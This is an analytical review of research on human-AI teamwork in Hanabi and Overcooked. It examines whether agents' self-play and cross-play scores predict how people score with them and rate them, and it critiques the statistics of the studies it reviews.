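Most of the hostility to Other-Play came from experienced players. Siu and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that they were experienced in Hanabi. They classed the 19 who answered 6 or 7 as experts and the other 10 as novices, so a "novice" could have mildly agreed, with a 5, that they were experienced. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, but the experts rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did. The difference was more than one standard deviation for teamwork, comfort, and mutual understanding between player and agent, and three-quarters of a standard deviation for how well the team was playing.

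These comparisons make the result look more certain than it is, because they treat three ratings from one person as if they came from three people. But the gap between the agents also depended on experience in the researchers' main statistical model, which accounts for repeated ratings, so the pattern is probably real, at least for these two agents.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognize familiar situations and know what a good partner would do in them, so they lose more when a partner is unpredictable. As evidence, they note that experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot but not in games with Other-Play. However, the correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to show that experience helped more with one agent than the other. The explanation is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

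Experience also affects which partner gets the higher score. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built an agent called piKL3 that looks for strong moves without straying far from human play. They first trained a model on about 240,000 online games to predict what a person would do. They then used a rule that gives each possible move, *a*, the probability

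$$P(a)\propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right]$$

Here π_human(*a*) is the probability that the human model would make the move, *Q*(*a*) is the number of points the team can expect if the agent makes it, and λ balances the two. A very large λ makes the agent play like the people in the data, while a very small one makes it choose the move with the highest expected score. The researchers used this rule to create simulated partners of different strengths, trained an agent to play with them using a similar weighting towards human moves, and added a search during play to catch serious mistakes. They compared piKL3 with a baseline agent trained to get the highest score when playing with a simple model that imitates human play.

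In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline and one with a human expert who had spent more than 500 hours on Hanabi. The software gave everyone a random username, and the agents paused before their moves so that players could not easily spot them. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Player's own description | Number of players | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With piKL3 |
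|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beginner** | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| **Intermediate** | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| **Expert** | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| **Everyone, including two newcomers** | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Most of these averages have standard errors of about 2 points, so the small differences between the two agents mean little. Human experts were the worst partners for beginners and the best for other experts, with whom they averaged 23.1 points, with a standard error of only 0.6. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a few well-known sets of conventions that serious players learn from forums and discussion groups. The same partner can therefore rank first or last depending on the other player, and a single AI-only score cannot match both rankings.

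The researchers then recruited experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. This time the players knew which agent they had, and they earned 60 cents a point. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the baseline, and reached a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the baseline. Hu and colleagues call these differences "strongly suggestive", with p-values of 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games. Those values match one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for piKL3. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11, so the evidence that piKL3 was better is weak.

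Experts scored higher with both agents here than in the single games, where the averages were 19.3 and 16.9. They had probably learned the agents' habits, although the researchers recruited this group separately, and the pay may have helped. Either way, a first game can underestimate how well an expert will eventually do with an agent.

The AI-only scores in this study could not have predicted which agent would win, because each agent was scored with a different simulated human, the one it had trained with. Each averaged about 23 points. Hu and colleagues did not collect ratings, so we can't tell whether experts who came to score well with the agents also came to like them.

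### Piers and Rainbow

A newer experiment again found a strong preference for a rule-based agent over a learned one. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers and two with the learned agent Rainbow. The students then rated each partner from 1 to 6 on two new questionnaires.

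| Average rating | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How cooperative the partner seemed** | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| **Sense of being a team** | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| **The partner was dependable** | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| **The partner was predictable** | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| **The student's own contribution and support** | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The students rated Piers close to the human partner, and equal on predictability, but rated Rainbow far below both. The gap in perceived cooperativity was 1.2 standard deviations between the two agents and 0.2 between Piers and the human. The students did not rate their own contribution lower when they played with Rainbow, which suggests that they blamed the agent for what went wrong.

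After playing but before giving their ratings, the students learned whether each partner had been a person or a program. Their attitudes to AI could therefore have affected the comparison between Piers and the human, but are less likely to explain the gap between two programs. The students came from university courses and mailing lists, not from Hanabi clubs, so dislike of a learned agent is evidently not limited to devoted players.

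This result is only weak evidence against cross-play, however. Rainbow had learned Hanabi by playing with Piers, and Attig and colleagues note that agents trained with a single partner usually make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else. A cross-play test with a varied pool would probably have given Rainbow a low score, in line with the students' ratings. The researchers report no game scores for either agent, with people or with AI partners, and they leave the relationship between ratings and performance to future work. It is therefore unclear whether students disliked Rainbow because it lost games or because of the way it played.

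### What two agents can show

The 2021 experiment shows that people do not always prefer the agent with the higher self-play score, because they preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, which had scored higher. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a universal rule, even though the researchers tested few agents. The experiment is less direct evidence against cross-play, because SmartBot had no cross-play score to compare.

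But comparing two agents cannot show how often a score correctly predicts which agent people prefer. If the agents differ in both AI-only score and average rating, the correlation between the two measures is always exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. A useless score would still be right half the time. A very good score that was right about four pairs in five would be wrong about one in five, and SmartBot and Other-Play could be such a pair. Adding a third agent barely helps, since the correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Recruiting more people makes each agent's average rating more precise but does not add agents to the comparison.

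It is also hard to say why people prefer one agent to another. SmartBot and Other-Play differ in their conventions, their predictability and the kinds of mistakes they make, and any of these differences could explain the preference. The researchers also tested only one Other-Play agent, and people might have liked one from another training run more or less.

Pooling the experiments is not enough to measure how strong the relationship is, because the researchers used different scoring rules and different kinds of players, and none of them reported cross-play scores, human-AI scores and ratings for the same set of agents. That measurement requires many agents and one common procedure. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) took this approach, retesting SmartBot and Other-Play alongside other agents.

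## The study that correlated AI-only scores with human ratings

In the 2025 study, Siu and colleagues measured the AI-only scores of eight Hanabi agents and had 241 people play with the agents and rate them. Agents with higher self-play scores received somewhat higher ratings. Between-algorithm cross-play, which Lucas and Allen had proposed as the more realistic test, barely correlated with the ratings once the researchers left out an agent that moves at random. The study covers four times as many agents as the earlier head-to-head comparison at the same laboratory, but eight is still few, and the hundreds of ratings make the correlations look much more precise than they are.

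### Eight agents and 241 players

The researchers began with 13 kinds of publicly available Hanabi agents, some in several versions, and had every agent play 125 games with every other. They then picked eight that covered a wide range of scores and playing habits.

Three of the eight are rule-based. RandomBot picks any legal move at random, HolmesBot works out what it can about its own hand and is willing to lose lives, and SmartBot is the agent that people had preferred in 2021. The other five learned the game through off-belief learning at levels 1, 2 and 4, Other-Play, and Any-Play, which is Lucas and Allen's own method. In Any-Play training, one player receives a secret number at the start of each game and learns a different style of play for each number. The pair earns extra reward when the second player can identify the number, so the second player learns to work with many styles. Only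 the second player takes part in later tests.

| Agent | Self-play score | Same-algorithm cross-play | Between-algorithm cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| **Other-Play** | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 2** | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| **SmartBot** | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |
| **Any-Play** | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
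| **HolmesBot** | 20.7 | – | 6.2 |
| **RandomBot** | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |

Most of the participants came from a subject pool at MIT, and the rest from university mailing lists. They watched a video about the rules and answered questions about sample positions, and the researchers turned away anyone who got too many wrong. 245 people finished, but four people's scores were lost to a server fault. Of the remaining 241, 93 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher on a seven-point scale, and a large group had never played.

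The software randomly chose two agents for each person and called them the "first bot" and the "second bot". The first of the four games with each agent was for practice and did not count towards pay or the analysis, which leaves 1,446 games. Siu and colleagues say the teamwork rating runs from 0 to 35, although six answers scored from 0 to 6 would have a maximum total of 36.

During the games, participants could also press a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves, and they told participants that pressing the button would not change how the partner played.

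### How closely the scores tracked the ratings

People rated RandomBot lowest, as expected. They gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings, which shows that people can like a learned agent at least as much as a rule-based one. They rated Other-Play and Any-Play lower than the off-belief agents, although those two had the best between-algorithm cross-play scores.

Siu and colleagues paired each individual rating with the rated agent's average AI-only score. They calculated each correlation with and without RandomBot because it is far from the other agents on most measures. The last column below shows the slope multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the group, leaving out RandomBot.

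| Score | Correlation with teamwork rating, all agents | Correlation without RandomBot | Rating points per point of score, without RandomBot | Predicted rating gap between the agents with the lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 0.447 | 0.168 | 1.05 | 3.7 |
| **Same-algorithm cross-play (five learned agents)** | – | 0.234 | 1.65 | 4.5 |
| **Between-algorithm cross-play** | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) | 0.11 | 1.1 |
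| **Human-AI score** | 0.350 | 0.203 | 0.20 | – |

HolmesBot and level 4 of off-belief learning, for example, differ by 3.5 points in self-play, so the fitted line predicts a 3.7-point difference in their ratings. Over six questions, that is about 0.6 of a step per question on a seven-point scale. The predicted difference based on between-algorithm cross-play is less than 0.2 of a step. The published slopes and correlations also imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, so two people rating the same agent would typically differ by more than 3.7 points.

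The correlations that include RandomBot mostly show that people prefer a competent partner to a random one. RandomBot alone accounts for about 85% of the variation in the eight self-play scores and about half of the variation in between-algorithm cross-play. Researchers can rule out a random player without a study, so the correlations that exclude RandomBot are the relevant ones for choosing between serious agents.

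Even among those seven agents, self-play scores are mostly too close together to distinguish good partners from bad ones. Five of the seven scored between 23.1 and 24.2 out of 25, including Other-Play and Any-Play, which people rated low, and two of the off-belief agents, which they rated high. HolmesBot and level 1 of off-belief learning account for two-thirds of the remaining variation in self-play scores. Since people liked the off-belief agents, the positive slope probably depends heavily on HolmesBot, a weak player.

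People gave only slightly higher ratings to agents with which they scored well. An extra 10 points in a person's average human-AI score went with a rating about 2 points higher.

### Why the best cross-play agents did poorly with people

People also scored lower with Other-Play and Any-Play than with the off-belief agents, so the reversal begins in the link between AI-only scores and human-AI scores. Siu and colleagues compare the three AI-only scores with human-AI scores in an appendix. With RandomBot excluded, all three correlations were statistically significant but generally small, and results with people varied widely even for the agents with the best AI-only scores.

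The researchers present the low ratings mainly as evidence against an assumption about preferences, but people also did worse with Other-Play and Any-Play, so some of the dislike may reflect the lower scores. To find out how much, the researchers would have to compare the ratings of people who achieved similar scores with different agents.

The pool of AI partners may explain the reversal. Between-algorithm cross-play treats every other algorithm as an unfamiliar partner, even a closely related one. Other-Play and Any-Play both build on the Simplified Action Decoder, which was in the pool along with several of its variants. Off-belief learning does not use that method.

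The same pattern was more extreme in the earlier pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen obtained from other researchers, 74 used the Simplified Action Decoder. With only partners from three older methods that were not designed for play with strangers, off-belief learning averaged 1.0 point, Other-Play 5.6 and Any-Play 7.4. Lucas and Allen doubted that the pool gave Any-Play an unfair advantage, because agents trained with the plain Simplified Action Decoder did worse in cross-play than agents from the two other old methods. Their argument is fair for Any-Play's lead over other versions of the same method, but less convincing for the very low scores of off-belief learning, which shares the least with the rest of the pool. Human players share none of this training with any of the agents.

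The agents' ways of giving hints are another possible cause. Levels 1 and 2 of off-belief learning stay close to the literal meaning of hints, which a beginner can follow after reading the rules. A person playing with Other-Play would have to learn its remaining conventions through mistakes that lose points. This explanation fits the ratings, but the researchers did not test it, for example by telling some players what an agent's hints meant.

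Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool of partners could have produced a stronger or weaker correlation with the ratings. They decided not to adjust theirs because choosing partners to get a desired result would be cherry-picking. Self-play's correlation with between-algorithm cross-play also depends on the agents studied. It is about 0.71 across the seven non-random agents in this study and −0.23 across Lucas and Allen's nine algorithms. The 2025 result therefore counts against one cross-play score from one pool, but does not show that a score from a better-chosen pool would fail to predict the ratings.

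### Varied, coordinated and obviously bad moves

The researchers also tested seven measures of how an agent behaves, all of which they could calculate from games between AI agents. Action entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of an agent's moves of type *x*. The 20 types are playing or discarding any of five cards and giving any of ten hints. An agent that always made the same type of move would score 0, and one that used all 20 equally would score about 3.0. Response entropy applies the same formula to the 400 combinations of a partner's move and the agent's reply.

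Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one player's move and the other player's next move, or how much knowing the first helps predict the second. It is zero if the moves are unrelated, and high if, say, a certain hint nearly always leads the partner to play a certain card. Context independence measures how consistently a kind of move goes with a particular feature of the game. Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer agents with low values, because Hanabi players have far more to communicate than 20 kinds of moves can express, so a good hint has to mean different things in different positions.

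The last three measures count moves that a person can judge at a glance. A dominated move is worse than some available alternative whatever the partner does. The researchers counted two kinds: discarding a card the agent should know is playable, and playing a card it should know is unplayable. They also counted how often an agent played a card it should know is playable, which they call a dominant move. All three definitions consider only the current turn.

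| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, all agents | Correlation without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Action entropy** | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| **Response entropy** | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| **Instantaneous coordination (curved fit)** | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| **Context independence** | −0.028 (not significant) | −0.218 |
| **Discarding a known playable card** | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| **Playing a known unplayable card** | 0.332 | 0.058 (not significant) |
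| **Playing a known playable card** | 0.421 | 0.166 |

Without RandomBot, coordination and action entropy have the strongest correlations in the study, well above the 0.168 for self-play. Siu and colleagues suggest that people like partners that use a wider variety of moves. They add that this may not hold elsewhere, since someone on a production line might want a partner that does the same thing every time.

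HolmesBot makes these correlations hard to interpret because it is an outlier even after RandomBot is removed. It loses games early, which limits the situations it faces and the moves it makes. When each agent is counted once, HolmesBot accounts for over half of the variation in action entropy among the seven non-random agents, about three-quarters of the variation in response entropy and four-fifths of the variation in context independence. The entropy measures may therefore reflect weak play more than a tendency to vary moves. RandomBot, the partner people liked least, has the highest action entropy, so a designer who rewarded an agent only for varied moves would push it towards playing like RandomBot.

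Siu and colleagues fitted coordination with a parabola and the other measures with straight lines, because they expected people to dislike both a partner that ignores them and one that reacts only to the last move. The ratings do peak in the middle. RandomBot has the lowest coordination score, 0.02, and Any-Play and HolmesBot have the highest, 0.44 and 0.45. The researchers suggest that the two high scorers rely on short-term signals that people cannot understand. But a parabola has one more number to adjust than a straight line, so it can never fit the same data worse, and here it only has to pass near seven or eight agents. This gives coordination an unfair advantage in the comparison with self-play.

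#### Dominated moves

The case for dominated moves is more convincing, partly because it does not rest entirely on averages. Here is how often each agent made the three kinds of moves in games with other AI agents:

| Agent | Discarded a known playable card | Played a known unplayable card | Played a known playable card |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 0.1% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
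| **Off-belief learning, level 2** | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 0.0% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| **Other-Play** | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| **Any-Play** | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| **SmartBot** | 0.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| **HolmesBot** | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| **RandomBot** | 4.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

Siu and colleagues write that a 1% increase in discards of playable cards "causes a 9-point (26%) drop in teamwork rating", but the non-random agents' rates range only from 0.0% to 0.5% of turns. Over that range the fitted line falls by about 4.5 points, slightly more than the gap for self-play. "Causes" is also too strong, because the two agents with the highest rates, HolmesBot and SmartBot, differ from the learned agents in many other ways.

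With all eight agents included, people appear to *like* partners that play cards they should know are unplayable. This is because RandomBot and HolmesBot lose so quickly that they rarely have the chance to make such plays. When the researchers left out both, the correlation became negative, at −0.155. Their reason for excluding HolmesBot is sensible, but a result that changes direction when two agents are left out is not very robust.

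Siu and colleagues suggest that these plays may help explain the low ratings of Other-Play and Any-Play, which made them on 1.2% of turns. The off-belief agents made them only slightly less often, on 0.8% to 1.0% of turns. Even with the steep slope the researchers found after excluding RandomBot and HolmesBot, that difference would account for only 1.3 to 2.6 rating points.

The button gives better evidence, because it records how people reacted to particular moves. When participants pressed it after an agent played a card, the card was known to be unplayable 43% of the time. When they pressed it after a discard, the agent had thrown away a known playable card 13% of the time. Both figures are high for moves that are so rare in AI-only games. However, the researchers did not report how often the agents made these moves with people, which may be more often than with other AI agents, and this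 weakens the comparison. Most of the moves that people objected to were not dominated moves, so avoiding dominated moves would remove only some of the complaints.

A move that looks dominated can still be good. For example, a player who knows that their partner is about to play an identical card loses nothing by discarding their own copy, and regains a hint token. Siu and colleagues compare such moves to "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol, which first looked like a mistake but turned out to be decisive. They suggest that designers either train agents to avoid such moves or explain them to the human partner beforehand. The first option would give up some points to keep the partner's trust.

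### Seven agents, not hundreds of ratings

The 241 participants each rated two agents, giving 482 ratings, about 410 of them for agents other than RandomBot. The published p-values match a calculation that treats all of these ratings as independent, but they aren't, because someone who is generous to one agent may be generous to the other. Siu and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for this in 2021, but in 2025 they used simple correlations.

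A bigger problem is that an AI-only score is a single number for each agent. The ratings from everyone who played with level 4 of off-belief learning were paired with the same self-play score, 24.2. The study therefore has only eight data points, or seven without RandomBot, for testing whether people like agents with high self-play scores. As in the two-agent experiments, recruiting more people would not increase the number of agents.

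This also affects the size of the correlations. People who play with the same agent rate it differently, and a score that is the same for all of them cannot explain those differences. The correlation across individual ratings is therefore smaller than the correlation across agents' average ratings. The exact relationship is

$$r_{\text{ratings}}=r_{\text{agents}}\times\sqrt{B}$$

where *B* is the share of the total variance in ratings that comes from differences between the agents' averages, with each agent weighted by the number of people who rated it. If *B* were 0.16, for example, a correlation of 0.5 across agents would shrink to 0.2 across ratings. The 0.168 for self-play may thus hide a stronger relationship between scores and average ratings.

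Siu and colleagues do not report *B* or make this adjustment, but their coordination result allows an outside check. Coordination is also a single number per agent. A curve based on it can do no better than predict every agent's average rating exactly, and in that case its correlation with the individual ratings would equal √*B*. So √*B* must be at least 0.332 without RandomBot and at least 0.517 with it. Dividing by these values gives the highest possible correlations across agents:

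| Score | Highest possible correlation across agents, with RandomBot | Highest possible correlation across agents, without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 0.447 ÷ 0.517 = 0.86 | 0.168 ÷ 0.332 = 0.51 |
| **Between-algorithm cross-play** | 0.370 ÷ 0.517 = 0.72 | 0.047 ÷ 0.332 = 0.14 |

The appendix gives slightly different values for the coordination fit, but using them would change these limits by at most 0.01. The true limits are lower if the agents' averages differ by more than the coordination curve captures. Same-algorithm cross-play has no comparable limit because its correlation covers only the five learned agents, and the researchers did not fit the coordination curve to those five alone.

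With seven agents, a correlation must be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with five agents, above 0.88. Even at its upper limit, the self-play correlation is not statistically significant. Across seven agents, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.14 has one from about −0.7 to 0.8. Three of the seven agents are versions of off-belief learning, so the agents are less varied than their number suggests.

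The data therefore do not establish that self-play scores predict people's ratings of serious agents, or that between-algorithm cross-play scores fail to predict them. The firmer finding is that the two agents with the best cross-play scores in this pool were not the ones people liked best.

The small number of agents also undermines the paper's closing advice. Siu and colleagues recommend training agents with a reward that blends task scores with the other measures, and suggest using the correlations to set the weights. But the measures overlap heavily, and when the researchers tried to estimate all their effects together, the results were too unstable to show which measures mattered after accounting for the others. Weights based on the separate correlations could reward the same quality several times.

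### Are AI partners a better guide than people?

Siu and colleagues found that several AI-only measures predicted human ratings better than the human-AI score did, which they call perhaps their most surprising result. They conclude that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts how a person will rate it better than its average score with people does.

They support this with two comparisons. Self-play does better than the human-AI score when RandomBot is included (0.447 to 0.350), and same-algorithm cross-play does better when RandomBot is excluded (0.234 to 0.203). The first comparison depends on an agent that nobody would choose. The second uses different sets of agents, because same-algorithm cross-play leaves out SmartBot and HolmesBot, while the human-AI score includes them. When the scores cover the same seven agents, the human-AI score does better than self-play (0.203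 to 0.168) and much better than between-algorithm cross-play (0.047).

Even that comparison is not like for like. The AI-only score is an agent's average over a large number of games, so luck hardly affects it. The human-AI score in this analysis is what one person achieved in three games, and it depends on the cards and on that person's skill as well as on the agent. It also varies among people who played with the same agent. Its correlation with ratings mixes two relationships:

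$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_sB_r}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_s)(1-B_r)}$$

The first term reflects whether agents with higher average human-AI scores get higher average ratings. The second reflects whether people who score higher than others with the same agent also rate it more highly. *B*ₛ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between agents, and *B*ᵣ is the corresponding share for ratings.

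Suppose the agents' average scores with people predicted their average ratings perfectly, and luck and skill had no effect on how people rated a given agent. If a quarter of the variance in scores and 12% of the variance in ratings came from differences between agents, the correlation would be √(0.25 × 0.12), or about 0.17. A perfect predictor of which agents people like could therefore look no better than self-play does in this study. The whole 0.203 correlation could instead come from people who enjoyed a good game and credited their partner.

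A fairer test would average each agent's human-AI scores over everyone who played with it, then compare those averages with the AI-only scores. The researchers had the data to do this. Until someone does, the study gives no good reason to prefer an agent's score with AI partners over its score with people.

### SmartBot, Other-Play and the missing agents

People gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar ratings in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the clear preference for SmartBot in 2021. Siu and colleagues say the new result largely supports the old one, but in 2021 the two agents had similar scores with people, not similar ratings. The paper is also not quite consistent about the new ratings. According to the appendix, people rated Other-Play and Any-Play markedly lower than the other agents, which include SmartBot, so SmartBot's ratings could not also have been similar to Other-Play's.

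Players' experience may explain the change. The hostility to Other-Play in 2021 came mostly from experienced players, who made up nearly two-thirds of the participants, whereas most of the 2025 participants knew little about Hanabi. Siu and colleagues asked about familiarity to compare experts with novices, but they left that analysis for later. If experience is the reason, the correlation between AI-only scores and ratings depends on who is playing as well as which agents the researchers choose.

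The comparison was also less direct in 2025. In 2021, everyone played with both agents and compared them, whereas in 2025 each person played with only two of the eight agents, so most people who rated SmartBot had never played with Other-Play. Other-Play was also added to the study late and has the fewest ratings, which makes its average the least certain.

None of the eight agents learned from records of human play. The researchers wanted to consider piKL3, which had done well with human players in 2022, and an agent that imitates human games, but the developers had not released either one. Nobody knows how such agents would score on the AI-only measures. An agent that follows human conventions might score modestly with AI partners that don't share those conventions and still be popular with people, which would weaken the correlation, or it might do well with both, which would strengthen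 it. With only seven non-random agents in the analysis, adding one or two could change the result considerably.

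## Comparisons of training methods in Overcooked and other real-time games

Most of the evidence that AI-only scores predict human reception comes from Overcooked. Researchers who propose a new training method usually compare it with several older ones, first with AI partners and then with people, and many also ask the people what they thought. In most of these studies the new method wins on nearly every measure, which seems to support cross-play as a predictor much more than the Hanabi results do. But only a few papers give enough numbers to compare the full rankings. In those papers, how the methods below first place rank with AI partners does little to predict how they rank with people.

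### Early results

Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that Overcooked agents with strong self-play scores did poorly with people. The agents had learned to rely on a partner that moved exactly as they did, which human partners didn't do. An agent trained with a model of human play did better with people overall. Self-play scores therefore looked unreliable, and later researchers turned to tests with unfamiliar AI partners.

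Strouse and colleagues tried to train an agent that works well with people without using any human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains a group of self-play agents from different random seeds and saves copies of each at several stages. The final agent then trains with all the saved copies, including the less skilled early ones, so it practices with partners whose habits and skill levels vary. This agent ranked first in tests with unfamiliar AI partners, in scores with people, and in people's stated preferences.

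People have also liked learned agents in a faster game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. Forty people played in a tournament with the agents and, in a survey, rated them more collaborative than human teammates. The agents were also stronger players, so the result fits the idea that people like partners who help them win. The study does not show whether scores from AI-only games could identify which of several agents people would like best.

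### Methods that came first with AI partners and with people

Three studies from 2026 repeat the pattern that Strouse and colleagues found. One builds on Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. A CEC agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in a vast number of randomly generated kitchens, so it cannot rely on a memorized route. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) extended CEC into Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP) in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a group of CEC agents and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. The new agent also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like a step later, which requires some idea of what its partner will do.

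Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one game of 200 time steps with an agent from each of six training methods, and then rated seven statements about the agent on a five-point scale. CECP had the highest average score in same-algorithm cross-play, in games with simulated humans and in games with real people. Participants also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The researchers do not claim that CECP led on the other four statements, which include how much people enjoyed playing with the agent and how well it coordinated with them. They give the scores and ratings only in charts, so readers cannot precisely compare the order of the other five methods.

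*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with a copy of itself and with partners made by a method called state blocking. The method penalizes each partner for coming close to certain situations in the game, so it must find another way to make the soup. The researchers compared state blocking with six other methods in the five standard Overcooked kitchens. Each of 40 people played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of method and kitchen, and after each game rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7. State blocking had the highest average cross-play score, the highest human-AI score in every kitchen and the highest average rating.

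The third study, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), used a burrito-making game in which each cook sees only a small area around itself. It trained an agent, PIP, to estimate where an out-of-sight partner is and what it will do next. With 12 unfamiliar AI partners, PIP averaged 120 points over four layouts, compared with 81 and 72 for two older methods, GOAT and GAMMA. The 66 people who played with all three scored highest with PIP, most often ranked it first for ease of cooperation, and rated it highest in all six survey categories.

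*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) gives evidence only on the reception link. It compares an ordinary self-play agent with one trained with extra rewards, drawn at random for each game, for jobs such as putting onions in the pot. The random rewards made that agent's training partners behave in many different ways. Fifty-nine people each made ten comparisons, two in each of the five kitchens. For each comparison, they played a 45-second round with each agent and chose the one they preferred. In four kitchens, people scored significantly higher with the agent trained with extra rewards and usually preferred it. In Forced Coordination they did neither, probably because the extra rewards there affected only one of the two cooks.

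The preference disappeared where the score advantage did, as expected if people prefer partners they score higher with. McDonald and Gonzalez did not measure cross-play or report whether each person preferred the agent they had scored higher with. In a second experiment, they found that people also value control over their partner, even when the score is the same.

### The order below first place

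Kang and colleagues present their human-AI scores as unlabelled bars, but another chart shows the average number of deliveries in games with people for six of the seven methods. The AI-only scores below are averages over the five kitchens.

| Method | What the agent trains with | Self-play score | Same-algorithm cross-play | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State blocking** | Its own copy and partners that take detours | 306 | 279 | 2.9 |
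| **Fictitious Co-Play** | Saved agents of varied skill | 222 | 224 | 1.4 |
| **CEC** | Its own copy in many kitchens | 180 | 156 | – |
| **Ordinary self-play training** | Its own copy | 280 | 154 | 1.2 |
| **GAMMA** | Partners invented by a model of partner behaviour | 148 | 153 | 1.4 |
| **E3T** | Its own copy, with random moves mixed in | 188 | 126 | 2.6 |
| **MEP** | A group of agents rewarded for behaving differently | 102 | 108 | 2.1 |

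State blocking does best with people. E3T and MEP come second and third, although they have the lowest cross-play scores. Across the six methods with delivery counts, the correlation between cross-play scores and deliveries is 0.25, but it falls to −0.61 when state blocking is excluded. These figures depend heavily on one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where cross-play scores range from 64 to 499. Leaving that kitchen out of the cross-play averages changes the correlations to 0.52 with state blocking and −0.07 without it.

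Self-play score is no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.13. Agents trained with ordinary self-play have the second-highest self-play score but make the fewest deliveries with people, much as Carroll and colleagues would have predicted.

However, deliveries are an imperfect substitute for the human-AI score. Kang and colleagues do not specify whether they counted the whole team's deliveries or only the AI's. For some methods, the same chart shows more items received than passed, which would be odd for a whole team, so the counts may cover only the AI. If so, an agent that left the serving to its human partner would look worse than it was.

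*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because it reports scores with AI partners, scores with people, and ratings in the same kitchen. Its agent, also called CooT, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It uses a record of its last five games with a partner to predict the best reply to that partner's habits. The researchers compared it with MEP and two other methods. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) trains an agent with partners that have odd preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes. The other method trains an agent to copy moves recorded from AI agents rather than people.

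In the human study, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring, rated each agent, and then chose the best one.

| Agent | Score with unfamiliar AI partners | Score with people | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HSP** | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| **MEP** | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
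| **CooT** | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| **Copying agent** | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |

HSP has the highest average with AI partners and the lowest with people. The correlation between the two scores is −0.09. The top three averages with AI partners are too close to rank reliably, since HSP's varied by about 10 points between training runs. But the 23-point gap between CooT and HSP with people also did not show up in the AI-only test. Over all five of the study's kitchens, CooT has the highest average with AI partners, 68.8, so a researcher using that average would have correctly picked it as the best. They would still have ranked the other three in the reverse of their order with people, with HSP first, then the copying agent, then MEP.

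The choice of AI partners may have made HSP look better than it is, because they had odd preferences of the same general kind as the partners HSP trains with. Few people play Overcooked with a fixed preference such as avoiding dishes. But CooT learned from games with similar partners and did well with people, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The ratings follow the human-AI scores more closely than they follow the AI-only scores. CooT and MEP come first and second in both human-AI score and ratings. The copying agent is the exception, because people scored 10 points more with it than with HSP but rated it lower for both collaboration and adaptivity.

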